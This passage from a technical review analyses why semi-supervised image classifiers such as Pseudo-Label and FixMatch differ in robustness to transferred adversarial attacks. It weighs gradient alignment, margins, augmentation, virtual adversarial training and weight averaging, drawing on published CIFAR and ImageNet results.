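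There is still a good argument that Pseudo-Label's gradients are unusually similar to the surrogate's. In Lee's original schedule, the unlabelled images don't contribute to the loss at first, so the network begins as an ordinary classifier trained on the labelled images. Jo and colleagues train their surrogate the same way, on the same images and probably with the same architecture. During that initial stage, the two networks differ only in their random starting weights, the order of the images and minor settings.

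Training on the unlabelled images then does little to separate the Pseudo-Label network from the surrogate. The pseudo-labels come from a network that closely resembles the surrogate, and they are mostly answers it already gives with some confidence. If the network recognises otters by a brittle texture, it will label new otters by that texture and learn to rely on it more. FixMatch starts from the same labelled images, but it has to give the same answer on a rotated, recoloured and partly covered copy of an image, where the texture may no longer help. This could make its gradient point in a different direction from the surrogate's.

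Pseudo-Label's accuracy of under 3% on CIFAR-10, against a surrogate that probably shared its architecture, is about what one would expect from an ordinary supervised classifier. In the experiments of Zhang, Hu and colleagues, PGD at 8/255 on a plainly trained ResNet-18 fooled four other plainly trained CIFAR-10 networks between 71% and 93% of the time, although all four had different architectures. The results of the other four methods may be the ones that need explaining. FixMatch, for example, loses only 38% of its correct answers on CIFAR-100 to the transferred PGD-10 attack.

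As a control, Jo and colleagues could have tested the attack on a second supervised network, trained on the same 10,000 labelled images from a different random start. If that network also kept about 3% accuracy on CIFAR-100, training on unlabelled images would have made no difference to Pseudo-Label's vulnerability.

The ReMixMatch results also count against the alignment argument. ReMixMatch is the only one of the five methods that uses mixup, which cut the cosine with a plain surrogate from 0.141 to 0.038 in Zhang, Hu and colleagues' tests. If low alignment protected a target, ReMixMatch should withstand the transferred attacks clearly better than FixMatch and FlexMatch, but the three are practically tied.

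### Jo and colleagues' supporting tests

Jo and colleagues ran three further tests that bear on gradient alignment. In one, which they call a toy experiment, they trained WRN-28-8 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, then computed the cosine between the gradients of an attack model and a target model for each pairing of datasets. The cosine was noticeably lower when the two networks were trained on different datasets.

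That supports the general idea only weakly. House numbers and photographs are very different images, so almost any theory of transfer would predict less agreement between networks trained on them. The experiment also compares datasets rather than training methods. It doesn't report the cosine between the surrogate and either Pseudo-Label or FixMatch, so it cannot explain why the two methods fare so differently on the same dataset.

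A more revealing test used other architectures. The attacker's network and the target's could each be a WRN-28-8, a ResNet-50 or a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Jo and colleagues report that accuracy fell by between 6% and 35%, depending on the networks and the attack. Whether those figures are percentage points or shares of clean accuracy, the drop is far smaller than in the main experiment, where Pseudo-Label lost 95% of its clean accuracy to PGD-10. They do not name the semi-supervised method used to train these targets, so the method could explain part of the difference. If they used Pseudo-Label throughout, the attacker needs more than the labelled images, and guessing the architecture correctly may matter more than having those images.

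They also varied the width of the surrogate while keeping the target fixed as a Pseudo-Label classifier with a WRN-28-8. The last digit in each name is the width. The table shows the accuracy that remained, in percent:

| Surrogate | FGSM | BIM | PGD-10 | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-2 | 13.83 | 7.94 | 8.35 | 6.47 |
| WRN-28-4 | 13.27 | 4.82 | 4.98 | 3.87 |
| WRN-28-6 | 12.92 | 3.67 | 3.71 | 2.97 |
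| WRN-28-8 | 11.08 | 3.52 | 3.41 | 2.73 |

Wider surrogates did more damage under every attack. Under PGD-10, most of the gain came from increasing the width from 2 to 4. Even the narrowest surrogate left Pseudo-Label with only 8.35% accuracy, so the surrogate's width does not have to match the target's exactly.

Jo and colleagues attribute the trend to larger attack models producing more accurate pseudo-labels. This is hard to follow, because they describe an attack model that produces no labels for the target and only supplies gradients, which it computes with the true labels. A wider surrogate is probably a more accurate classifier, and it is also more similar to the target. Either could improve the attack. Extending the table to a WRN-28-12 would help separate the two effects, because the attack should stop improving beyond width 8 if similarity matters most, but keep improving as long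 as the surrogate's accuracy does if accuracy matters most.

The trend also seems to conflict with Demontis and colleagues' finding that simple surrogates transfer better. But they simplified their neural networks through regularisation, keeping the number of units the same. A wide network with strong regularisation can be smoother than a narrow one without it, so the two results need not conflict.

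### Alignment, margins or steep gradients?

Pseudo-Label might also do badly because the images lie closer to its class boundaries. Its lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 makes this likely, since a classifier that gets more images wrong probably also gets more of them only just right. Another possibility is that its outputs change more steeply with the pixels. Either would make a moderately aligned attack more damaging.

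The example with the target gradient (0.5, −0.3, 0.2) shows how easily these explanations can be confused. Suppose the loss must rise by 0.08 to change the image's predicted class. An attack from a surrogate with the third sign wrong raises it by only 0.06 and fails. The attack would succeed if the surrogate had the correct sign, which would increase the rise to 0.10, if the image were closer to the boundary and needed a rise of only 0.05, or if the target's gradient were twice as large, which would double the rise to 0.12. In all three cases, the published table would show only lower accuracy.

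Margins and gradients are hard to compare between networks even with full access to them. Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten makes the lead of the correct class ten times larger and its slope ten times steeper, but changes no prediction. What counts is the ratio:

distance to the boundary ≈ lead of the correct class / sum of the absolute slopes of that lead

In the cat and dog example, the distance was 0.3/3.5, or 0.086. To tell whether a short distance comes from a small lead or a steep slope, one would first have to rescale each network's logits to the same typical spread. Using the slope of the loss instead would be misleading, because it shrinks towards zero as the network becomes more confident.

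The FGSM figures allow a rough estimate of how much each explanation contributes. Suppose every correctly classified image has its own breaking point, the fraction of the white-box step's effect that is enough to flip it, and that these breaking points follow an exponential distribution. If the transferred step has relative strength r, then

retention under transferred FGSM = (retention under white-box FGSM)^r

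For Pseudo-Label, the two retentions are 20.3% and 13.8%, which gives r = 0.80. For the other methods, r ranges from 0.39 for FlexMatch to 0.66 for SimMatch. If the transferred step had a relative strength in that range, it would have left the Pseudo-Label classifier with an accuracy between 17% and 29%. Its actual accuracy was 12.9%, compared with 44.9% for FixMatch. By this estimate, at least about half of that gap arises because Pseudo-Label is easier to fool, whichever model supplies the gradient, and the rest comes from better alignment.

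This estimate is rough and could be well off. It assumes that the transferred step has the same relative strength for every image, and that one white-box step shows how much damage an attacker with full access to the network can do. If the Pseudo-Label network's loss surface curves sharply, white-box FGSM understates how vulnerable the network is, and r comes out too high.

Extra attack steps on the surrogate make the attack more effective against Pseudo-Label and less effective against the other four classifiers, which is another hint of alignment. If the extra steps simply made the push on a target stronger or weaker, all five accuracies should move in the same direction, whatever the margins. This inference is not certain, because extra steps may strengthen the push on some images and weaken it on others, and the net effect could then depend on the margins.

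Four measurements on the existing classifiers, plus one newly trained surrogate, would separate the explanations much better:

| Measurement | Better alignment predicts | Smaller margins predict | Steeper gradients predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign agreement with the surrogate, weighted by the target's slopes | Highest for Pseudo-Label | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Lead of the correct class, on a common scale | No clear difference | Smallest for Pseudo-Label | No clear difference |
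| Slope of that lead, on the same scale | No clear difference | No clear difference | Steepest for Pseudo-Label |
| White-box ε that does as much damage as a transferred 8/255 | Closest to 8/255 for Pseudo-Label | Similar for all five | Similar for all five |
| Attack from a surrogate trained with FixMatch | Pseudo-Label loses much of its disadvantage | Pseudo-Label remains the weakest | Pseudo-Label remains the weakest |

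The matching ε is perhaps the most useful of these, since it requires only ordinary attacks at several strengths. If a transferred attack at 8/255 leaves a network with the same accuracy as a white-box attack at 2/255, the transferred attack is about a quarter as strong, regardless of how close the images lie to the decision boundaries. The explanations can also be true together, and the estimate from the FGSM figures suggests that they are.

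### Why one step can transfer as well as ten

Ten small steps nearly always work better than one large step on the surrogate, but they may not on another network, as the results for every method except Pseudo-Label show.

*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes the surrogate's gradient as a mixture of a component shared with other networks and a component specific to the surrogate. The surrogate-specific component lies mostly in rapidly alternating pixel patterns. An attack that repeatedly follows the gradient's sign adds this component at every step, so the component builds up in the final perturbation. This is one way to understand overfitting to the surrogate, a weakness that *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) attributes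 to both FGSM and PGD.

Transfer also depends on how far each pixel value moves. FGSM changes almost every pixel value by the full ε, but in PGD the gradient's sign can flip between steps, so a pixel value may move back and forth and end close to where it started. Suppose the target's gradient is (0.5, −0.3, 0.2) and the surrogate's gradient has the wrong sign for the third input. FGSM moves the three inputs by (0.1, −0.1, −0.1), which raises the target's loss by 0.05 + 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.06. If PGD instead settles at (0.1, −0.02, −0.1), because moving the second input further would not raise the surrogate's loss, the target's loss rises by only 0.05 + 0.006 − 0.02 = 0.036.

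This does not make FGSM the better transfer attack in general. In *SemiAdv*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers through a surrogate and fooled them 55.6% of the time with FGSM, 75.6% with BIM and 81.8% with PGD. Extra steps also help against Pseudo-Label at every surrogate width Jo and colleagues tried. Iteration helps when the later, more specialised part of the perturbation still fits the target, or when a single full step overshoots.

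### What if the attacker also used FixMatch?

*SemiAdv* comes closest to testing a surrogate trained with a method like FixMatch. Fan and colleagues assume an attacker who has only unlabelled images but can query the target for labels on some of them, once each. The attacker then trains a surrogate on these newly labelled images and the remaining unlabelled ones, using a method much like MixMatch, the forerunner of ReMixMatch. The targets were trained on one half of the dataset, and the attacker used the other half.

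With 100 labelled images from CIFAR-10, the surrogate matched the target 51.7% of the time, and a modified PGD attack fooled the target 47.5% of the time. With 1,600 images, the match rose to 84.9% and the success rate to 84.3%. A competing attack, which chooses its queries by active learning, reached 72.5% with 6,400 queries. Semi-supervised learning can therefore make a good surrogate from few labels. But Fan and colleagues' targets were ordinary supervised networks, so their results do not show how well FixMatch would withstand the attack. Their attacker also learned the target's answers, including its mistakes, while Jo and colleagues' attacker never contacts the target.

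FixMatch's strong augmentation could make it a worse surrogate. In tests by Zhang, Hu and colleagues at 8/255, attacks built on a plain ResNet-18 fooled a ResNet-50 79.9% of the time. This fell to 63.9% when the surrogate was trained with large Cutout patches, and to 19.5% with CutMix on nine images in ten. On ImageNet, attacks built on vision transformers trained with mixup and RandAugment, which supplies FixMatch's strong distortions, transferred worse to all six targets than attacks built on transformers trained without either. The transformers trained without them also used a different optimiser and no pre-training, so augmentation may not fully explain the difference.

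Training the surrogate with the target's augmentation did not reliably restore the attack's success. In the earlier table, a surrogate trained with mixup has a cosine of 0.160 with a mixup target, about four times that of a plain surrogate, yet it fools that target only 54% of the time, compared with 69% for the plain surrogate. The matched surrogate did slightly better only with Cutout. Alignment at the original image helps little if the surrogate's gradient changes quickly as the attack moves away from that image. Zhang, Hu and colleagues measure this change by the largest curvature of the loss surface, and call a network with low curvature smooth. On CIFAR-10, smoothness and alignment together accounted for 77% to 92% of the variation in success among surrogates.

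Training the surrogate with FixMatch would help the attack transfer because the surrogate would be more accurate and would learn from the same unlabelled images as the target. Strong augmentation could reduce transfer by making the surrogate's loss surface rougher, as most of the augmentations in these tests did on CIFAR-10. Against a FixMatch target, the FixMatch surrogate would probably still beat the plain one, since FixMatch includes a Cutout-like patch and does not blend labels. No experiment testing this was found.

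Zhang, Hu and colleagues built smoother surrogates by combining sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights where small changes barely affect the loss, with a penalty on how strongly the logits respond to changes in the pixels. Attacks built on these surrogates fooled targets trained with Cutout, CutMix, mixup or label smoothing 94% to 98% of the time, compared with 69% to 79% for a plain surrogate, and the attacker did not need to know how the target had been trained. Mild adversarial training of the surrogate also helped against most targets, but heavy adversarial training reduced alignment too much. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also treats robust models as potentially better surrogates. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), which reviews transfer attacks, concludes that how well a surrogate's gradients generalise is crucial, and adds that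 success against ordinary targets does not always carry over to defended ones.

Surrogates like these might lower the accuracy of FixMatch and SimMatch much more than Jo and colleagues' plain surrogate did. They could hardly lower Pseudo-Label's accuracy much further, since it is already down to 3.5%.

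## Does training on random distortions protect against chosen ones?

ReMixMatch, FixMatch, FlexMatch and SimMatch all train a network to keep the same prediction when an image is heavily distorted. This training probably protects against an attacker's changes much less than one would expect, because harmful perturbations are extremely rare among all possible small changes, and a method that samples distortions at random almost never trains on one.

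### Average and largest disagreement

Let D be 1 if a network gives two images different classes and 0 if it gives them the same class. (Training uses a smooth substitute such as the cross-entropy.) Consistency regularisation with random augmentation lowers

average disagreement = average of D(x, T(x)) over random distortions T

while resistance to attacks depends on

largest disagreement = maximum of D(x, x′) over all x′ within ε of x

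The average disagreement can be much smaller than the largest. In the three-input cat and dog example, only one of the eight possible changes flips the class, so the average is 1/8 and the largest is 1.

The two objectives also cover different images. Most of FixMatch's strong distortions produce images far outside the box of radius 8/255. Even the mildest brightness change that Sohn and colleagues list multiplies every pixel value by 0.95, which lowers a value of 240 by 12 grey levels, more than the 8 the box allows. A network can learn to recognise a rotated otter with a patch over its head and still change its classification when a faint pattern is added to the original picture.

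### How rare is a harmful perturbation?

Take a linear score on a CIFAR image with 3,072 values, and suppose every weight has the same size m, some positive and some negative. By Goodfellow and colleagues' sum, FGSM shifts the score by

ε × m × 3,072

With random signs, most contributions cancel. Each one is +εm or −εm with equal chance and has a variance of ε²m². The variances add up, so the typical shift is the square root of their sum:

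ε × m × √3,072 ≈ ε × m × 55

The chosen perturbation moves the score about 55 times as far as typical random noise of the same size. If a chosen change of eight grey levels is just enough to change an image's predicted class, random noise would need about 440 levels to have the same typical effect, but pixel values only go up to 255. Equal weights give the largest factor, and it falls to about 44 if the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero.

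Longer training does little to close this gap. With Sohn and colleagues' settings, FixMatch processes 448 unlabelled images in each of about a million updates, or roughly 9,400 distorted copies of each CIFAR image. If those copies were random sign patterns, the most harmful of the 9,400 would on average shift the score by 3.8 times the typical amount. That is 7% of the shift the attacker achieves, and the copies are not all tried on the same network, because its weights change during training. Real augmentations are not sign noise, so these figures only illustrate how poorly random sampling finds the worst case.

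The square-root rule holds surprisingly well for deep networks, even though they are not linear. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that if the boundaries between classes are flat enough, random noise must be about √d times as large as the smallest harmful perturbation to change a classifier's answer, where d is the number of inputs. They measured size by Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squared changes. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) extends the rule for linear classifiers to noise drawn uniformly from other shapes, including the l-infinity ball.

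Fawzi and colleagues also studied an attacker who can search only a random subset of directions. Their theory predicts that an attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions needs a change ten times as large as one who can search them all. They measured a factor of about eleven on a small CIFAR-10 network. Almost entirely random noise therefore becomes much more harmful when an attacker can choose even a small part of it.

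### What consistency over a whole neighbourhood would guarantee

One theory of semi-supervised learning gives consistency a central role, but it defines consistency by the largest disagreement between a classifier's predictions for an image and for its distorted versions. In *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) set out to explain why a network trained on pseudo-labels can become more accurate than the network that supplied them. In their analysis, a first classifier learns from the labelled images and assigns the pseudo-labels. A second learns to match those labels while staying consistent.

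The neighbourhood B(x) of an image x contains all augmented versions of x and every point within a small Euclidean distance of one of them. A classifier's inconsistency R is the share of images x for which it assigns at least one point in B(x) a different class from x.

Wei and colleagues make two assumptions about the data. Separation means that the true class almost never changes within B(x), so a perfect classifier has an inconsistency of at most a small number μ. Expansion means that images of one class are well connected. Two images are neighbours if their neighbourhoods overlap, and the neighbours of any small group of images in a class must make up a share of that class at least c times the group's own. The result on pseudo-labels requires c to exceed 3 and the first classifier to mislabel less than a third of every class.

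Suppose the first classifier calls some otters beavers. By expansion, those pictures have many neighbours among the correctly labelled otters. A consistent second classifier cannot easily keep the wrong labels, because it would have to extend them to these neighbours and contradict a larger number of correct labels. Dropping the wrong labels costs less. For the classifier that minimises their combined objective, Wei and colleagues prove that

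error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × error of the pseudo-labels + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

With c = 6, pseudo-labels that are wrong 15% of the time and μ = 0.1%, the error is at most about 6.2%.

One test of the expansion assumption used computer-generated pictures in ten broad classes. The classifier mislabelled 6.3% of the pictures, and a search found a mislabelled picture near 20% of all the pictures. This suggests an expansion factor of about 3 for the mistakes as a whole, but the theorem requires a factor above 3 for every small group within each class.

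The theorem limits clean error and does not mention attacks. A limit on attacked error follows in one step, however. An image withstands every change in B(x) if the classifier gets the original right and does not change its answer anywhere in B(x), so

error under the worst change in B(x) ≤ clean error + R

Low worst-case inconsistency would therefore protect the classifier, at least within B(x), but FixMatch's training does not ensure it. FixMatch penalises disagreement only on the one distorted copy it draws, and only when the network is confident about the weak copy. Suppose that for every image, one change in 10,000 within B(x) flips the class. The average disagreement is then 0.01%, which would barely affect training, even though the worst-case inconsistency R is 100%.

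Ye and colleagues' FixMatch classifier got 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images right and none under AutoAttack at 8/255. If B(x) included every image within 8/255 of x, R would be at least 0.95. Wei and colleagues' bound for arbitrary classifiers contains the term 2c/(c − 1) × R, so for this classifier it would allow an error of more than 150% and guarantee nothing. Their theory can explain FixMatch's clean accuracy only with much smaller neighbourhoods, and it is unclear whether those would still expand enough.

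*MaxMatch* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2022) modifies FixMatch to move partway towards the worst case. It makes several augmented copies of each unlabelled image and trains on the one whose prediction differs most from the original's. However, this selects the worst of only a few random samples. The most harmful of 16 random sign patterns would on average shift a linear score by 1.8 times the typical amount, compared with 55 times for the chosen pattern.

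Jiang and colleagues also derive an upper bound on robust error from worst-case consistency, but it is too loose to be useful. They assume that each of the n outputs lies between a and 1 − a for some small a. Every term in the cross-entropy between two predictions is then at least a × ln(1/(1 − a)), even if the predictions are identical. Their bound divides the sum of n such terms by n × a × ln(1/(1 − a)), so its first part is always at least 1, or 100% error. The simpler inequality above avoids this problem.

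### Virtual adversarial training

An older method searches for the harmful direction instead of waiting to draw it by chance. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, train on

labelled loss + α × average of D(p(x), p(x + r))

where r is the change of Euclidean length at most ε that moves the prediction most. D is now the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(c) ln(p(c)/p′(c)), which is zero when the two predictions p and p′ agree. The average covers labelled and unlabelled images, and α is 1 in all their experiments. The method does not need true labels because it compares the network with its own current prediction, which serves as a "virtual" label. (Adversarial training with true labels is a separate defence.)

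The search for r cannot start the way FGSM does. At r = 0 the two predictions are identical and D is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero and gives no direction. Miyato and colleagues use the curvature instead. Close to the image,

D ≈ ½ rᵀHr

where the matrix H describes how quickly the prediction changes in each direction. The most harmful r points along the main eigenvector of H, the direction in which the curvature is greatest. Computing H for thousands of pixel values would take far too long, but a technique called power iteration can approximate this direction without it:

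1. Draw a random direction d.
2. Move the image a tiny distance along d, one millionth of a unit, and compute the gradient of D there.
3. Rescale that gradient to length ε and use it as r.

Repeating step 2 from the new direction improves the estimate. For a linear classifier with two classes, one round gives the exact direction. If the classifier has weights w and gives "cat" a probability of p, then H equals p(1 − p) × wwᵀ, so the gradient in step 2 is a multiple of w for almost any d. For example, if w is (2, −1, 0.5) and the random direction d is (0.6, 0, 0.8), their dot product is 2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.6, so the gradient points in the same direction as w.

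A deep network may be sensitive to several directions. If the curvature along one direction is nine times that along another, a starting direction halfway between them ends up within about 6 degrees of the more sensitive one after one round. Miyato and colleagues found one round was enough in practice. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, the test error was 14.2% with one round and 14.3% with four.

"Virtual Adversarial Training" also includes the comparison most relevant to FixMatch, which keeps the loss and the length of the perturbation r the same but leaves r in its random starting direction instead of searching for an adversarial one. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, the clean error was 18.6% with random directions and 14.9% with adversarial ones. With 100 labelled handwritten digits, the errors were 6.8% and 1.4%.

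The linear case suggests why. The divergence grows with the square of the change in score, so a 55-fold difference in the shift becomes a 3,072-fold difference in the loss. Random directions therefore produce almost no training signal about the direction that needs correcting. They also make the signal noisier, but noise cannot be the whole explanation. On handwritten digits, Miyato and colleagues averaged over nine random directions at each update and still got a worse result than with a single searched direction.

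These errors were measured on clean images, where virtual adversarial training is now far behind. With 250 CIFAR-10 labels, Sohn and colleagues measured an error of 36.0% for virtual adversarial training and 5.1% for FixMatch.

Miyato and colleagues tested robustness once. They trained one CIFAR-10 network with their method, virtual adversarial training, and one without, computed perturbations against each, and tested both networks on both sets. The network trained with their method made far fewer errors on both sets up to a perturbation length of about 1, where the pictures were still recognisable. The test suited their method because the perturbations came from the same kind of search as those used in training. *Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data* (Najafi, Maeda and colleagues, 2019) also lists virtual adversarial training as robust and Pseudo-Label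 as not. Three of the method's four developers co-wrote that paper.

### A test under the same attack

An experiment with a different purpose provides a more independent comparison. In *Improving Performance of Semi-Supervised Learning by Adversarial Attacks*, Yang, Kim and Kim (2023) wanted to know which pseudo-labels to trust, and reasoned that a prediction is more likely to be correct if an attack doesn't change it. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with 4,000 labels using virtual adversarial training, MixMatch and FixMatch, and attacked each one with white-box FGSM.

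Yang and colleagues published counts over the 10,000 test images, including how many a classifier got right both before and under attack. FGSM targeted the classifier's predicted class, which is the true class for any image it already gets right, so the counts convert directly into accuracy under attack. The table gives percentages at the setting they call ε = 1.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Correct before and after FGSM | Retention |
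|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual adversarial training | 85.25 | 75.87 | 89.0 |
| MixMatch | 89.99 | 60.54 | 67.3 |
| FixMatch | 94.13 | 63.85 | 67.8 |

Virtual adversarial training was the least accurate method on clean images but the most accurate under attack, by 12 points. At ε = 2, its classifier still got 65.43% right, slightly more than FixMatch did at ε = 1. Higher accuracy on clean images therefore does not always mean higher accuracy under attack. The result is also consistent with the difference between training on distortions in searched directions and training on distortions in random ones.

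MixMatch uses only mild augmentation, while FixMatch adds strong distortions, yet both kept about two thirds of their clean accuracy under attack. If strong augmentation protected a network against small chosen changes, FixMatch should have kept a larger share. They also differ in other ways, including MixMatch's blending of images, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The counts look reliable. The correct predictions that changed under attack and those that stayed the same add up to exactly the published clean accuracy for FixMatch, and for virtual adversarial training at all five values of ε. The MixMatch counts add up to 10,003 images instead of 10,000, an error too small to matter.

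Yang and colleagues do not state the units of ε, but ε = 1 most plausibly means one grey level, or 1/255 of the pixel range, since a change across the full range would erase the photographs. If so, their result conflicts with that of Wang, Tu and colleagues, whose FixMatch classifier kept only 31% accuracy with the same number of labels at what also appears to be one grey level. Differences in the networks or their training might explain this, but neither paper gives enough detail to tell.

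Assuming grey levels, virtual adversarial training also loses accuracy quickly as the attack gets stronger:

| ε | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before and after FGSM (%) | 75.87 | 65.43 | 54.94 | 47.16 | 36.84 |

Even the largest of these is below the eight levels used in most other experiments. All the attacks also took a single step, and single-step attacks can make a network look much more robust than it is. This is a particular concern for a method that trains on perturbations from a one-step search, because the network may learn to resist mainly that kind of step. Testing with PGD at 8/255 would show how much of the 12-point advantage is real, but no such result for this classifier was found.

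### Noisy Student: strong distortions at a large scale

Random distortions might protect a network better with far more data. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, combined pseudo-labels with strong augmentation on a far larger scale than any CIFAR experiment. They trained a network on the labelled ImageNet photographs and used it to label 300 million others. They then trained a second network, at least as large as the first, on both sets, distorting the images with RandAugment and randomly switching off some of the network's units and layers. They repeated the cycle three times, each time using the newest network to label the images.

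The final network, an EfficientNet-L2, reached 88.4% accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs, compared with 85.5% for the same architecture without this training. Xie and colleagues then attacked both versions:

| Attack | Without Noisy Student | With Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 2 | – | 11% higher |
| PGD-10, ε = 16 | 1.1% | 4.4% |

They do not state the scale of ε, but the values make sense only as grey levels. The advantage under FGSM grew as ε increased. The gain under PGD was small, since the improved network still misclassified more than 95% of the attacked images.

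Noisy Student training helped greatly with image changes that were not aimed at the network, but only slightly with changes computed against it. On a benchmark of blur, fog, snow and similar corruptions, it cut a standard error score from 42.5 to 28.3. On a collection of photographs selected because they are hard for classifiers, it raised accuracy from 49.6% to 83.7%.

That slight gain may not come from the strong distortions. Xie and colleagues also applied RandAugment to the baselines in their study of smaller networks. If they did the same for the large network's baseline, the gain comes from the pseudo-labelled images and the rest of the procedure.

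The attack figures are also hard to compare with those for CIFAR, as Xie and colleagues warn. Their images measure 800 by 800 pixels and each cont 1.92 million values. For a linear score with equal-sized weights, a chosen perturbation would move the score nearly 1,400 times as far as typical random noise, compared with 55 times for a CIFAR image. The same limit per pixel allows a much stronger attack on large photographs, so the 4.4% does not predict how a Noisy Student network would do on small ones.

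## Which training ingredients could explain the differences between methods?

Strong augmentation is the clearest difference between Pseudo-Label and the other four methods, but it cannot explain why SimMatch does better than the other three that use it. The five classifiers that Jo and colleagues tested share so many components that comparing some pairs works as an ablation, an experiment that changes one component and keeps the rest, although they did not set out to test individual ingredients.

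The table gives each method's accuracy minus FixMatch's, in percentage points.

| | Clean | Transferred FGSM | Transferred BIM | Transferred PGD-10 | Transferred PGD-100 | White-box FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-Label | −13.75 | −32.02 | −43.22 | −44.11 | −41.79 | −14.50 |
| FlexMatch | +0.83 | +1.21 | −0.50 | −0.48 | −0.57 | −3.06 |
| ReMixMatch | +0.94 | +1.21 | −0.11 | −0.66 | −1.22 | +4.05 |
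| SimMatch | +1.99 | +5.13 | +6.20 | +6.33 | +7.19 | +16.05 |

Mean Teacher's results under white-box FGSM had a standard deviation of 1.0 point across training runs. If these classifiers vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and the white-box differences for FlexMatch, ReMixMatch and SimMatch are 2.2, 2.9 and 11 standard deviations. The estimate of variation comes from another method and dataset, but it suggests that SimMatch's difference is much harder to explain by run-to-run variation than the other two.

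### What each pair can show

FixMatch and FlexMatch give the clearest comparison because they differ only in their confidence thresholds. They perform almost equally under transferred attacks, so class-wise thresholds have no clear effect there. FlexMatch scores 3 points lower under white-box FGSM, but each method was run only once, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

ReMixMatch differs from FixMatch in several ways, including mixup, rotation prediction and distribution alignment. It shows no clear gain under transferred attacks, but the individual ingredients could still have effects that cancel out. For example, mixup could add three points while rotation prediction removes three. ReMixMatch's 4-point gain under white-box FGSM is only slightly larger than the gap between FixMatch and FlexMatch, two nearly identical methods.

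SimMatch adds distribution alignment and the comparison with stored labelled images. ReMixMatch also uses distribution alignment but gets no benefit under transfer, so alignment probably doesn't explain SimMatch's lead. The comparison with labelled images is the best remaining explanation.

Pseudo-Label differs from FixMatch mainly in lacking strong augmentation, though other settings may differ as well. FixMatch's accuracy is 44 points higher under transferred PGD-10 but only 14.5 points higher under white-box FGSM, hardly more than its lead on clean images. FixMatch still keeps 30% of its correct answers under the white-box attack, compared with 14% for Pseudo-Label. Even so, most of the advantage associated with strong augmentation appears only when the attacker has to use another network's gradients.

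### Strong augmentation

Direct evidence on strong augmentation under ordinary training (without adversarial perturbations) comes from a neighbouring field, self-supervised learning. Self-supervised methods train a network on unlabelled images, using a task made from the images themselves, and then fit a classifier on top. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) attacked several such networks on ImageNet. One was BYOL, which learns to predict the representation of one distorted copy of a photograph from another copy. Some versions of BYOL are trained with fewer kinds of distortion.

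The *Supplementary Material* reports that under white-box FGSM at ε = 0.25, BYOL kept 37% of its clean accuracy when trained without colour distortions, 45% with only crops and colour distortions, and 51% to 53% with the full set, whatever the batch size. More varied distortions therefore went with better resistance. However, the *Supplementary Material* does not state the scale of ε, and the accuracies are believable only if ε is measured in grey levels, which makes 0.25 a quarter of one level. At ε = 1, twenty steps of PGD reduced every version to 1.3% accuracy or less.

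Strong augmentation helps robustness more when it is combined with adversarial training. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255 and tested them with a mixture of attacks about as strong as AutoAttack. The table shows their accuracy under these attacks. All the networks used weight averaging, which replaces the final weights with a running average over training.

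| Augmentation | Attacked accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 49.74 |
| Padding and random crops | 54.44 |
| RandAugment | 55.46 |
| Mixup | 55.62 |
| RandAugment without its three most harmful operations | 56.51 |
| CutMix | 57.50 |
| CutMix with the reduced RandAugment | 58.09 |

Mild augmentation accounts for more than half of the total gain. RandAugment, which supplies FixMatch's strong distortions, adds only one point. This difference is weak evidence because Rebuffi and colleagues trained two networks per setting and kept the better one.

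Some distortions did harm. When the researchers trained with one RandAugment operation at a time, inverting all colours gave results 5 to 7 points below those of the median operation. Posterising, which reduces the number of brightness levels, lowered results by up to 4 points. Solarising, which inverts only the bright pixels and is one of FixMatch's augmentations, lowered them by about 2 points at one strength and made no difference at another. The researchers suspect that augmentation helps robustness only if it preserves fine local detail. A pasted patch keeps its detail, whereas blending two photographs spoils detail across the whole image.

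If that is right, FixMatch's distortions are a poor choice for robustness, even though they work very well for clean accuracy. But this is still a hypothesis about adversarial training, and nobody appears to have repeated the one-operation test on an ordinary semi-supervised classifier.

### Weight averaging

With τ = 0.999, the averaged weights θ′ follow the current weights θ by the rule

θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ

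so each update contributes a thousandth of the new average. In Rebuffi and colleagues' adversarial training, averaging raised attacked accuracy from 53.66% to 54.44% with padding and crops. With CutMix the benefit was larger, and without averaging, CutMix was no better than padding and crops.

They explain this by robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but falls on the test images. Averaging works somewhat like a vote among networks from different moments of training, and it helps if those networks are equally good and make different mistakes. With CutMix, three snapshots had similar accuracy under attack, but each made, on average, 888 errors in 10,000 that neither of the others made. Averaging helped most with no augmentation, where it raised accuracy from 42.27% to 49.74%, and this fits their explanation badly because overfitting should be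 worst there.

There is no evidence of a comparable benefit from weight averaging under ordinary training. Mean Teacher, which relies on it, still lost nearly all its accuracy under white-box PGD. Jo and colleagues also probably used the same averaging for all five methods, in which case it is unlikely to explain the differences among them.

### Mixup

A blended image can be written as

λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂ = x₁ + (1 − λ)(x₂ − x₁)

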